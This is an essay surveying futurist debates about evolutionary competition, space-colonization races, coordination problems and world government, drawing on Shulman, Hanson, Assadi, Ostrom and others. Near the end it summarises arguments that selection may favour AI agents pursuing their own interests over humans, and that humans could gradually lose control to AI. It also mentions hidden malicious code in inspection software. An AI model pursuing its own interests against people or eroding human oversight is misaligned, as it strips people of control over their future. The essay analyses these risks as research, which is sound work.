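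The technology would preserve the Locusts' values as faithfully as the Eudaimonians'. This is enough for Shulman, who only needs to show that good values are no harder to keep than bad ones. But someone must first launch probes with good values. A commenter asked why anyone would do this when they would gain nothing personally. Shulman replied that sending the first probes would take a huge collective effort, and that people would be unlikely to unite behind a plan to spread Locusts.

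### A race with very few generations

In Hanson's model, selection acts over thousands of generations, but Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way to settle the universe in two or three. In their scenario, a civilization takes Mercury apart over about 31 years and turns it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the sun. It uses the energy to fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe builds another swarm when it arrives and fires probes at nearly every star in its new galaxy.

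Nobody has to stop on the way to gather resources, because crossing empty space at a steady speed takes no energy. In their plan, the launches would use at most about six hours of the sun's output, assuming the 30-gram replicator and a swarm that captures a third of the sun's light. With a 500-ton replicator, the same launches could take up to 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

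Selection could do little in so short a race. With the formula used earlier, a type that begins at 1% of the population and has a 1% advantage per generation would reach only about 1.03% after three generations. Even a type that doubled its ratio to the others each generation would reach only 7.5%. The future would mostly belong to whoever launched the first probes, whatever their values.

Few generations of colonies can still include many generations of minds, since uploads living in a colony could copy themselves every day. Longer hops therefore limit selection at the frontier but not inside a colony, where only good record-keeping or good government could do so.

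Direct launches might also lose to a faster method. *Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post written in response to Armstrong and Sandberg, proposes probes that collect matter and multiply while still moving. A fleet of them could sweep through a galaxy at once. An ordinary probe that had arrived 20,000 years earlier could have settled a radius of at most 20,000 light-years, so in a galaxy as large as ours the fleet would take most of the rest. The fleet's passengers could also improve their engines on the way, so competition would continue throughout the journey. The post concludes that travellers might burn most of the universe's resources as rocket fuel.

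A commenter objected that a moving probe would have to bring everything it picked up to its own speed, which would take an enormous amount of energy. The post's author agreed about the energy but thought probes could stop rarely and still average over 90% of the speed of light. Nobody has worked out the engineering, so the proposal shows only that the number of generations depends on technology.

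### What speed costs near the limit

Even a race with few generations could be wasteful if every competitor used most of its resources to get ahead. The energy needed to accelerate a mass *m* to speed *v* is (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This energy rises without limit as *v* approaches *c*, while each further increase in speed saves less time.

| Speed | Energy needed, as a multiple of *mc*² | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
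|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 111,111 years |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 101,010 years |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 100,100 years |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 | 100,010 years |

Traveling at 0.9999*c* instead of 0.999*c* takes more than three times as much energy and saves 90 years on a journey of about 100,000 years. A civilization with no rivals would rarely use the extra energy. But if the first to arrive gets the whole galaxy, a 90-year lead is worth as much as a 9,000-year lead, and a civilization in a race might use almost any amount of energy to gain it.

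Sandberg shows that if two groups leave from the same place and each knows the other's plans, the one with more resources can send equally heavy probes to all the same targets a little faster and win them all. This is a problem for Shulman's even split. Eudaimonians with 49% of the resources might end up with nothing, even though their values don't slow them down.

Physical limits weaken this result. At these speeds, thin gas hits a probe like a particle beam. Sandberg estimates that it would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 0.9966*c*, though a long, thin probe could go somewhat faster. Once both groups reach the highest speed their probes can survive, extra energy no longer helps, so the poorer group can compete again.

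These limits also cap how much fuel is worth burning. Sandberg calculates that the solar system could supply the resources needed to reach *γ* = 2, and that even an absurd *γ* of 100 million would take the resources of a region only 464 times as wide. That region has 100 million times the volume, but 100 million solar systems are only about 0.1% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. He concludes that fast settlement needn't waste a significant share of the resources it reaches.

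However, competitors who can't go any faster can still send more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, and says that buying them could use up any amount of resources. Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about borders in 1998, recently made a similar point with a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what each spends. If they spend *a* and *b*, the first player ends up with

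0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Each does best by spending 0.25, and they then split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to the same split without spending anything, each would have a full galaxy, so the race uses up a quarter of what they could have had.

The main question is whether devoting more resources to colonization secures a larger share. Others in the discussion thought that a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed, and that using more would make no difference. Dai answered that there might be a limit to how far a probe can usefully go in one hop, so that colonies halfway across the universe would keep finding new targets worth fighting over. One participant who had looked into the physics had once thought it likely that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a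 galaxy's resources, but now put the chance at about 30%. This participant noted that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. But sending more and more ships to fight for each system might still be ruinous, and nobody has settled the question.

### Threats that good people cannot copy

Shulman's plan also assumes that the Eudaimonians can keep what they claim. If the Locusts could easily seize settled systems, both sides would have to keep arming after the race, and the Eudaimonians might never get to enjoy what they had won. Sandberg assumes that owners are safe because they could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off. This threat deters only invaders who want the resources, and it depends on defenders having an advantage.

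Even without an invasion, patient altruists may be at a disadvantage in bargaining. Dai illustrates this with another game. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, then B, and each may start a war, surrender or do neither. An attacker has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both players are destroyed. If neither attacks or surrenders, each has an even chance of winning.

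B would attack if it got the chance, because it prefers a 60% chance of victory to 50%. A expects this, so it surrenders, which is worth 2 to A, compared with 1.8 for attacking first and 1.2 for waiting for B's attack. The players were equally strong and equally patient, and A lost everything because it cared more about avoiding destruction. Shulman's Eudaimonians can match the Locusts' speed, but they can't easily become as indifferent to destruction.

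### What the reply leaves of the case for a singleton

If Shulman is right, selection doesn't automatically eliminate good values, and Bostrom's inference that a power with rivals will lose ground fails for any power patient enough to match their growth. A singleton could still be worth having, but its supporters would have to base their case on waste, conflict or drifting values, and show how serious each is likely to be.

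The reply also raises the standard for a singleton. On the scale used earlier, a good singleton scores 1 and an even split without waste scores 0.5. Creating a singleton is then worthwhile only if its chance of turning out well is more than 50% when a bad one scores 0, or more than 75% when a bad one scores −1. If the race wastes a quarter of all resources, as in Dai's model, the future without a singleton scores 0.375, and the required chances fall to about 38% and 69%. They would fall further if the Eudaimonians started with a small share or lost it through threats.

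Ending competition would not guarantee a good result either. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian struggle, but points out that its rulers might run simulations of wild nature, including its suffering, or build minds that learn through pain.

In the comments on *Relativistic Colonization*, a reader argued that the danger of waste was a reason to form a singleton before anyone develops powerful space technology. The author instead asked what kind of coordination would prevent the waste, since a limit on how settlers race might be enough. Any such limit would have to be set early. Sandberg doubts that settlement has to be wasteful, but he warns that nobody can enforce an agreement across the distances involved, so the losses could be enormous if settlers lose contact before they have good ground rules.

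## Ways to restrain competition without a world government

Shulman's patient colonists compete until the race ends, whereas a world government might forbid the race altogether. Assadi (2023) adds two other possibilities. Independent powers could agree to limit their competition, or defence could become so strong that each could ignore the others. If either would work, Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is doubtful, unless these arrangements also count as singletons.

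### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi judges this by what the dominant powers would have done if they could have set the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone half satisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a market or an election that somebody set up on purpose. Under this definition, an evolutionary future could still turn out well.

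The main historical example is again the spread of farming, which fed more people from the same land but left early farmers less healthy. As farmers won territory, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. A band could refuse to farm, but it couldn't stop its neighbours, and no Stone Age institution could have made the choice for everyone.

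The example shows that competition can spread a way of life that leaves people worse off, but it is weaker evidence about where such a process ends. As Assadi notes, most people today descend mostly from those sickly farmers, yet they are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them.

Competition could keep the fittest practices dominant once technology stops advancing, and it could also change what people want. A later generation might then gain full control of its future, but it would use that control to pursue values that competition had already shaped.

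Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent this:

- **World government:** a single authority bans practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run.
- **Strong multilateral coordination:** independent powers jointly stop one another from adopting such practices.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** holding resources is so much easier than seizing them that a group can live as it likes, whatever its competitors do.

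A world government could form gradually, if states gave real powers to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but can't use force against a state that defies it. One country could also conquer the others after a burst of economic growth. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15% to 95%. That jump is bigger than Britain's, because growing about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, as Britain did, would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Several countries might also speed up together, leaving the balance of power much the same.

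### How the fishers of Alanya share the sea

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) examined claims similar to the view that only a singleton can restrain competition. Some experts had written that only a government with strong powers of coercion could save shared pastures, forests and fisheries, and others that only private property could. Ostrom pointed out that they couldn't both be right, and argued that both claims were too sweeping.

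A powerful enforcer needs good information. In Ostrom's example, two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze, while a herder who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with a loss of 1. A government that always fines overgrazers 2 solves the problem, because overgrazing alone then earns 9, less than the 10 from holding back. But suppose the government judges correctly only 70% of the time, and otherwise fines the innocent or lets the guilty go. If one herder holds back, the other now earns 9.6 on average by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back. Both herders therefore overgraze and lose 1.4 each, which is worse than the zero they would each earn with no government.

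With a fine of 2, the government has to be right more than 75% of the time. Raising the fine to 10 lowers this threshold to 55%, but at that level of accuracy an honest herder would lose 4.5 on average to mistaken fines. A singleton that taxed or banned dangerous kinds of mind would face the same difficulty, since it would have to recognize them first.

Ostrom's best-known counterexample to the "only way" claims comes from Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. About 100 people fished there in small boats. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition raised everyone's costs. Members of a local cooperative, which included about half the fishers, began experimenting with rules. They arrived at the system Ostrom describes after more than a decade of trial and error.

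Each September, the fishers list everyone eligible and name every usable site. They space the sites far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block fish from reaching the next, then draw lots for starting positions. Every boat moves one site east each day from September to January, and one site west each day from January to May. Because the fish migrate along the coast and back, this rotation gives everyone an equal chance at the best sites. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, records 34 sites and 37 boats in 1983. Crews who drew no site could rest, mend their nets or fish with longlines until their turn came.

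The system needs almost no outside enforcement. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early, so anyone who tries to take the site will run into them. The other fishers will side with the fisher whose turn it is because they will want the same protection on their own turns. According to Ostrom, violations were few and the fishers easily settled them at the local coffeehouse, though SES Library also mentions threats of violence.

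Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, uses game theory to explain why fishers keep to such arrangements. Suppose a good site yields 14 and a poor one 6. If two fishers share the good site, they get 7 each, which is still more than the 6 at the poor site, so both go there and catch 14 in total instead of 20. A single lottery wouldn't solve this, because the loser would rather share the good site than accept the poor one. If they take turns, each averages 10 a day. If one cheats and the other responds by crowding the good site too, the cheat goes back to 7. With many boats in the rotation, a cheat who stays at one good site also wrongs a different colleague every day.

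Assadi writes that the fishers of Alanya needed no outside power, which is nearly right. They monitor and enforce their agreement themselves, and it isn't legally binding. But they leave a signed copy with the mayor and the local police, and a national law gives cooperatives authority over "local arrangements". Unlike great powers, the fishers also live under a state.

Other communities have failed at this, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia among Ostrom's cases (Acheson 2011). Many of her ideas came from studying small, tight-knit communities, and Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* leaves open how far those ideas can guide governance of the open ocean. In Kaivanto's account, Alanya's rules work because watching for cheats costs almost nothing and the fishers catch them almost at once. Monitoring large offshore sites would be expensive.

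Monitoring would be far harder in space, where Hanson's "sooners" could be light-years away before anyone noticed that they had left. The Alanya fishery is a counterexample to the claim that only an outside authority can protect a commons, but it gives little reason to expect success at an expanding frontier. An agreement would have a better chance while all the parties were still close enough to see one another's launches.

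Larger groups have sometimes coordinated without a common ruler. Assadi cites the international campaign to limit ozone-damaging CFCs and the routing of internet traffic among networks that no central authority can compel. Neither required participants to give up much power relative to their rivals, as a limit on growth or settlement would.

### Why rival powers fail to make deals

War wastes resources, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, argues that private information and the difficulty of making binding promises can hinder such a settlement.

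An invented example shows how private information can prevent a peaceful settlement. Two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If both agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first can expect 48 from war and the second 32. Any division that gives the first between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting. But if each has secret weapons and believes its own chance is 70%, each expects 56 from war. No division of 100 can give both of them that much, so they fight.

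They could avoid this by revealing their strength, but doing so may weaken them. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without helping an enemy prevent the retaliation. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, might solve this problem. Reliable lie detectors, which don't yet exist, could let leaders prove how determined they are. Assadi warns that technology might instead make deception easier.

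Even states that agree about their relative strength have to trust each other's promises. If the stronger state accepts 60% of the territory, that territory may make it stronger still, and it can then demand more. The weaker state, expecting this, may prefer to fight at once. Businesses solve this problem with contracts that a government enforces, but sovereign states have no government above them.

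Under one proposal, each party to an agreement deposits money that it loses if it cheats. A state that would gain 10 by cheating has no reason to do so if it would forfeit 15. Criminals already use cryptographic versions of such deposits, for example in ransomware payments, and states might one day use more robust ones. But the deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating, and if cheating could win a whole galaxy, no state could afford a large enough deposit.

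Rivals might also build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement against their own makers. Each side would then have to trust a machine that its enemy had helped design. Assadi illustrates the risk with a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a nuclear disarmament inspection and tried to hide malicious behaviour in it from expert judges. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a genuine warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes and keep its real weapons.

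Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi doubts this because, if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to read or change than our brains are for us.

Coordination would also be easier if everyone wanted the same things. Disagreements that seem to be about values may be about facts, which better research could settle, or careful reflection may lead most people to similar moral views. Growing wealth could also help, because people who already have plenty usually value further gains less and have more to lose by fighting for them. But this depends on present human psychology. Carlsmith's "locusts", which always want more, would be just as ready to fight after a thousandfold increase in wealth.

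### Remote islands and isolated galaxies

Groups that can't be conquered don't need an agreement to keep their way of life. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they lacked the ships to reach the most remote islands. The Andamanese could keep foraging however productive farming was elsewhere, and some still live much as people did in the Stone Age.

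Distance protected them only until sailors learned to cross it, so the example also shows how a defensive advantage can end. A way of life that depends on such an advantage needs some assurance that no later invention will remove it.

The expansion of the universe might eventually provide that assurance. In tens of billions of years, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel or send a signal between them, so each group would be safe from the others.

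This protection would come very late, since the universe is now only about 14 billion years old. It would also not limit competition inside each group. A civilization would have to hold its territory until the separation, perhaps by competing hard and postponing the life it wanted, as Shulman proposed. Assadi doubts that people would give up so much for benefits so far away. They would have to give up less if defenders gained an advantage earlier, but nobody knows whether future weapons will favour attackers or defenders.

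### A lower bound on the odds

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that strong coordination then fails as well, and a 50% chance that defence then doesn't restrain competition either. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. It could be higher because a world government might form and then fail to restrain competition. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

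The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, but patient altruists might win the competition, as Christiano hoped, and produce a future that many people would have chosen. If there were a 30% chance of something like this, the 15% would fall to 10.5%.

The probabilities also have to be conditional, as in the formula. Reliable lie detectors, for example, would make both a world government and a treaty easier to create. If no world government forms, that may be because nobody could build such detectors, which would make a treaty less likely too. Ignoring this link and putting the chance of failed coordination at 40% instead of 60% would give a minimum of 10%, which is too low.

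Humanity might also die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI before competition takes effect, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that neither happens. With a 20% risk of such a catastrophe, a result of 15% falls to 12%.

The formula is most useful for showing how confident an optimist has to be. To bring the minimum down to 1%, an optimist who considered the three conditions equally likely would have to give each about a 78% chance of holding if the ones before it had failed. One who changed only the example's figure for a world government would have to raise it to about 97%. But a high chance of an evolutionary future wouldn't show that the future was likely to be bad, since that depends on what competition favours.

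### Is strong coordination already a singleton?

Assadi admits that the line between a world government and strong coordination is fuzzy. Max Weber defined a state as holding a monopoly on legitimate force. By that definition, it is unclear whether the American states were one state or many during their loose confederation from 1781 to 1789. A similar confederation of the whole world would be just as hard to classify.

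Bostrom's concept of a singleton is even broader, since it includes the stable alliance described in the 2004 essay and the shared values described in the 2005 note. By this definition, much of what Assadi offers as an alternative to a world government would count as a singleton. This makes Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution much easier to defend, but the claim then gives no special support to a world state or to Alexander's Gardener.

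Suppose instead that a singleton must be able to make new decisions for everyone, such as changing taxes or reallocating territory. A treaty that only limited when probes could leave would not qualify, because its members would remain independent in everything else. The claim that only a singleton can permanently protect what people value is then much more informative, but a single treaty of this kind that did so would refute it.

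Much depends on whether a fixed set of rules could restrain competition. Alanya's rotation settles who fishes where, but a crew can still gain from better gear, more skill or harder work. That does no harm in a fishery. In Bostrom's second scenario, however, competition leads to harder and harder work until no leisure is left. If great powers agreed to stop racing for stars, they might instead compete by making their citizens work longer. A treaty would then need new rules whenever competitors found something else to sacrifice, and a body that could write those rules and enforce them against any member. Such a body would closely resemble a singleton, even on the narrower definition.

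This is a good reply on Bostrom's behalf, but it fails if defenders have a strong advantage over attackers. If a hundred star systems could reach one another but never conquer one another, nobody would rule them all, so there would be no singleton on either definition. Each system could still protect art and leisure at home if it managed competition among its own people. That would meet Bostrom's weaker goal of keeping eudaemonic life in existence, though not his stronger goal of maximizing the resources devoted to it.

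### Selection among machines

Recent writers have applied the same premise to AI on Earth, in a period well before mind uploading or interstellar settlement. The term "value erosion" comes from Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, who used it for the existential risk that an evolutionary future might pose.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, which could include AI agents. Species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. In the same way, AI agents might last longer if they pursued their own interests with little regard for people. If they were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. This is worse than Bostrom's scenarios in one respect, because uploads would at least start out with human values.

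One weakness of the comparison with wild species is that people choose which AI systems to build and buy, just as breeders choose which dogs to keep. Breeders have often favoured tame animals. Selection by customers could likewise favour helpful AI systems, for as long as customers still had the power to choose and could tell helpful systems from those that only seemed helpful.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose that power without any machine trying to seize it. Economies and governments serve people partly because both need workers and taxpayers. As AI gets better at most jobs, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Wages will shrink, leaving consumers less money to influence what companies make. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens.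 Companies can also spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that resemble Bostrom's two ways of losing a competition. People might stay rich while controlling an ever smaller part of the economy, or machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

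The paper calls for protecting human influence, measuring how much of it people have lost, and studying how AI systems and institutions behave when many of them interact. Making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough, because the designers face the same competitive pressure as everyone else. The paper proposes some ways to slow the process, but concludes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

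This is a problem for treaties, since the governments that would have to sign and enforce them might already have stopped serving their citizens. But it doesn't much strengthen the case for a world government. A world government that ran on machine labour and taxed machine profits would need its people just as little, so it could end competition among states and still ignore the people living in them.

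Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice harm and resist it. They may act before it arrives, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could produce political movements, new laws and serious conflict long before machines have replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

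This makes a steady loss of human power less likely, but resistance doesn't necessarily restrain competition. If the citizens of one country get AI limited, its rivals may pull ahead. Resistance would have to spread to all the leading powers or lead them to an agreement, which brings back the problems of trust and enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give states more influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organize.

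### Whether trying would help

*The choice transition* is more hopeful about human control, arguing that the remaining barriers to choosing the world's long-run course are now a matter of degree, not kind. Assadi is more cautious and measures the tractability of value erosion by how much an effort to stop it would reduce its probability. If the best realistic effort lowered the risk from 15% to 14%, the tractability would be one percentage point.

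Assadi suspects that the true figure is low compared with the figure for more immediate dangers. Someone who fears value erosion because competition has usually mattered more than decisions in history should also doubt that their own decisions will change much. This counts against anyone who believes both that competition is nearly irresistible and that their own plan will stop it. The objection isn't decisive, because technologies such as AI might give decision-makers control over the future that no earlier generation had.

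Some actions may be worthwhile even if nobody can end competition. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject Bostrom's principle that people who want to improve the long-term future should make reducing existential risk their overwhelming priority. They argue that the principle treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and that people can also make a large difference by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent. If they are right, a treaty that protected a tenth of the reachable stars for eudaemonic life could be very valuable, even if competition were free to shape the rest.

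Efforts to stop value erosion can also make other dangers worse. Assadi's main example is that promoting a world government raises the risk of a possibly permanent global tyranny. If a campaign for world government cut the chance of value erosion by two percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by three, it would do more harm than good unless value erosion was at least one and a half times as bad as tyranny. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be a better approach. A treaty among independent states would at least let the others stay independent if one became a dictatorship.

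## Hanson's case against world government

Hanson has come to fear that even a mild world government might slowly ruin civilization, while Assadi worries that one could become a permanent tyranny. Since 1998 Hanson has returned to the topic of coordination in a book chapter and in posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He now considers weak competition between cultures one of humanity's biggest problems.

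### The crucial era

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson describes life near the edge of a colonization wave a million years from now, when technology long ago stopped improving much. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He offers the scenario partly as a baseline for judging other scenarios.

Which future we get depends on how well colonists coordinate during a "crucial era" that begins when competitive interstellar colonization first becomes possible. The home system may still be able to punish people who leave without permission then, because it is growing richer and more advanced. Suppose a rogue ship leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, and 50 years later the home system builds ships that are twice as fast. They catch the rogue after another 50 years, 10 light-years out. If ships have stopped getting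 faster, the home system never catches it. Once enough colonists with different goals have got far enough away, threats and rewards from home no longer affect the frontier.

At one extreme, Hanson imagines a strong central government that lasts a million years and colonists who all have nearly the same personality, by which he means their goals and habits of action. Each colonist works to prevent any deviation in neighbours, descendants and even their own future self. If they all want to expand slowly, they will. This requires more uniformity than Bostrom's plan for loyal colonists, who would have to share only a desire to obey the basic laws.

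Without coordination, colonists race as they do in the 1998 model. Those at the front spend little on luxuries, and their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals and most people in history. Hanson thinks they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in such lives.

Hanson is more hopeful about the region behind the front in the chapter than in the 1998 paper. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind to settle permanently. These colonists could fill the abandoned systems and keep them, since attacking a developed system would take more resources than it gained. Selection works only weakly against leaving such people behind, so Hanson expects their way of life to be somewhat arbitrary.

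This matters for Bostrom's argument because competition at the front would not determine how most of the settled region lived. Arbitrary habits may not be good, but Shulman's patient colonists could decide in advance what kind of society to leave behind. Hanson adds that local selection might eventually favour some of these societies over others, but he doesn't try to model this.

He also suggests that an intense race could produce cooperation. Related colonists might form a "thread" running back from the frontier, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same place. Threads that did this well would gain a growing share of the frontier, but they would still compete with one another. They resemble the regions Wei Dai had asked about ten years earlier.

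Hanson declines to praise or condemn this future. He can imagine better and worse worlds, and says his attitude to this one must depend on which alternatives are realistic.

### Are subsistence lives worth living?

Bostrom's second scenario is frightening partly because its inhabitants do little except work. Hanson agrees that most of our distant descendants will probably be poor, but he doesn't think this makes their lives bad.

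In his 2009 post *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson argues that average income can't keep rising forever. If it doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, while our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. He expects a Malthusian condition to return unless strong central controls limit births, but he says people will be "basically happy" in it.

On this view, our own age is the unusual one. Hanson expects our descendants to have more in common with ancient hunters than with us, because those hunters also lived near subsistence and behaved in ways that suited their world. We are rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help us last. He thinks later generations will be dismayed at how few children we had and how much we spent on medicine that didn't make us healthier.

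Hanson uses "dream time" to mean a period of delusion, while Alexander, who borrowed the term, uses it for a precious period that competition will end. Hanson imagines future tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long adaptive ages ahead, were horrified, and tried in vain to prevent them.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes such a world in detail. Its uploads, which he calls "ems", spend most of their time working for wages near subsistence. On The Jim Rutt Show, he pointed out that human wages have been near that level for most of history, and that most animals have also lived near subsistence. He has also said that the book's world contains a great deal he values, probably more than ours does.

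The comparison with history shows that poverty doesn't make a life worthless, since few people would say that nearly all their ancestors would have been better off unborn. It is weaker evidence about minds that employers have selected and copied for their output. Medieval peasants had festivals, songs and children, but such things could disappear from the lives of minds selected for output.

Whether a crowded, poor world would be better than a rich one also depends on how we compare populations. Suppose the same resources can support a million people at 100 times subsistence or 100 million people at subsistence. If we judge by total wellbeing, the poorer world is better as long as each poor life has more than 1% of the wellbeing of a rich one. Someone who cares about average wellbeing, or about achievements that need leisure, may prefer the smaller population.

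None of this answers Bostrom's first scenario. If the workers have no experiences, there are no subsistence lives to add up.

### A ruling class without rivals

Hanson thinks the world has already moved some way towards central control. In *The World Forager Elite*, he asks why one country's rules can hold back a technology everywhere, when some rival ought to profit by allowing it. Most countries copied American rules on aircraft and radio frequencies, for example, and China did not defy the consensus against human cloning, although many had expected it to. He thinks elites around the world talk to one another and reach a consensus, and regulators who depart from it get blamed if something goes wrong.

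His most dramatic example is the Covid pandemic. Health authorities had planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones, but after elites changed their minds, most of the world adopted lockdowns and masks. The consensus had limits, since Sweden refused to impose a general lockdown. A reader suggested that rules may converge because regulators everywhere learn what works. Hanson replies that many of the shared policies are not obviously right, and that countries test too few alternatives to find out.

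In another Overcoming Bias post, he predicts that this informal elite will become an entrenched world ruling class. Large democracies usually divide into two camps, but a single stable coalition runs most firms, clubs and small towns. Hanson suspects the world is becoming more like a small town. It once had many unconnected powers, then two sides in the world wars and the Cold War, and then one dominant coalition.

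An insecure ruling class might repress dissent, while a secure one might tolerate it but focus on dividing the spoils. Either way, its members would care more about keeping their position than about improving society. Pressure to conform would discourage innovation, and global institutions would decay. Civilization might then decline or even destroy itself. Hanson thinks this process could take centuries.

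This theory of history rests on a handful of cases, and the trend may not continue. A reader of the later post *Beware Competent World Govt* objected that the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the European Union are all getting weaker.

### Why institutions might rot

*Will World Government Rot?* defends the claim about decay more fully. Hanson grants that global governance can prevent wars between states, make trade easier and deal with problems like climate change. He weighs these benefits against the difficulty of ruling very different populations and the danger of a single point of failure. He adds that some kinds of systems get worse with age, a problem he thinks other writers have neglected.

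Software is his clearest case. Programmers begin with parts that are fairly independent. As they add features and adapt the program to new machines, the parts come to depend on one another, so each change takes more work than the last. A reorganization can help for a while, but owners almost always eventually discard a large program and write a new one. Legal codes also become more tangled, though Emperor Justinian simplified Rome's. Empires rise and fall, and Hanson later cited a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

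A car can last indefinitely if its owner keeps replacing the worn parts. According to a post on decay at Overcoming Bias, this rarely works for firms or organisms, because their parts change together as they adapt and nobody can simply swap one out.

Life on Earth and competitive industries have kept improving even though individual organisms and firms decay, because new ones replace the old. A world government would have no replacement waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten independent states has a 10% chance of collapsing in a given century. The chance that all ten collapse is one in 10 billion, whereas a single world state with the same weakness has a 10% chance of a collapse that would affect everyone. This example favors the independent states because it ignores that a war or a plague could hit all ten at once, and that a world government might prevent the war.

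Hanson's evidence for "rot" is also mixed. He reports that older firms grow more slowly, but that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. He ends with open questions, including whether a world government could avoid decay by staying simple and modular. A reader similarly proposed a central body that would deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave most other matters to smaller units.

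Such a government would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the rot argument, like his worry about bureaucracy, counts mainly against a world state that manages everything. A few fixed laws would be less likely to become tangled, but they could still do harm if they became outdated and nobody could change them.

### Closing the frontier

Bostrom expected a singleton to settle space carefully, but in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a world government would be strongly tempted to forbid settlement beyond some manageable distance.

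Hanson starts by supposing that within a few centuries a world government provides the benefits people hope for from global control, by limiting population growth, managing capitalist competition and stopping values from drifting. Some futurists also want it to prevent evolution from eliminating consciousness, which Bostrom feared. An independent colony could abandon all these policies, outgrow the home system and compete with its industries. Colonies would also lower the status of the people who ran the central government.

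Distance would make the colonies hard to control from home, and a single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo every success in controlling the others. A ban on colonization may therefore look like the only safe policy.

A ban might be hard to enforce too. One reader noted that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could stop everyone from leaving forever. A civilization that enforced a ban would be at a disadvantage if it ever met aliens who had kept expanding, but Hanson thinks people would give little weight to a danger perhaps a billion years away compared with present concerns. He also speculates that if any UFOs are alien craft, their makers must have enforced such a ban on themselves for millions of years.

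A permanent ban on settling distant stars would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's own standard of wasted potential. A government that confined everyone to a few nearby stars to protect what people value would leave almost the whole galaxy unused.

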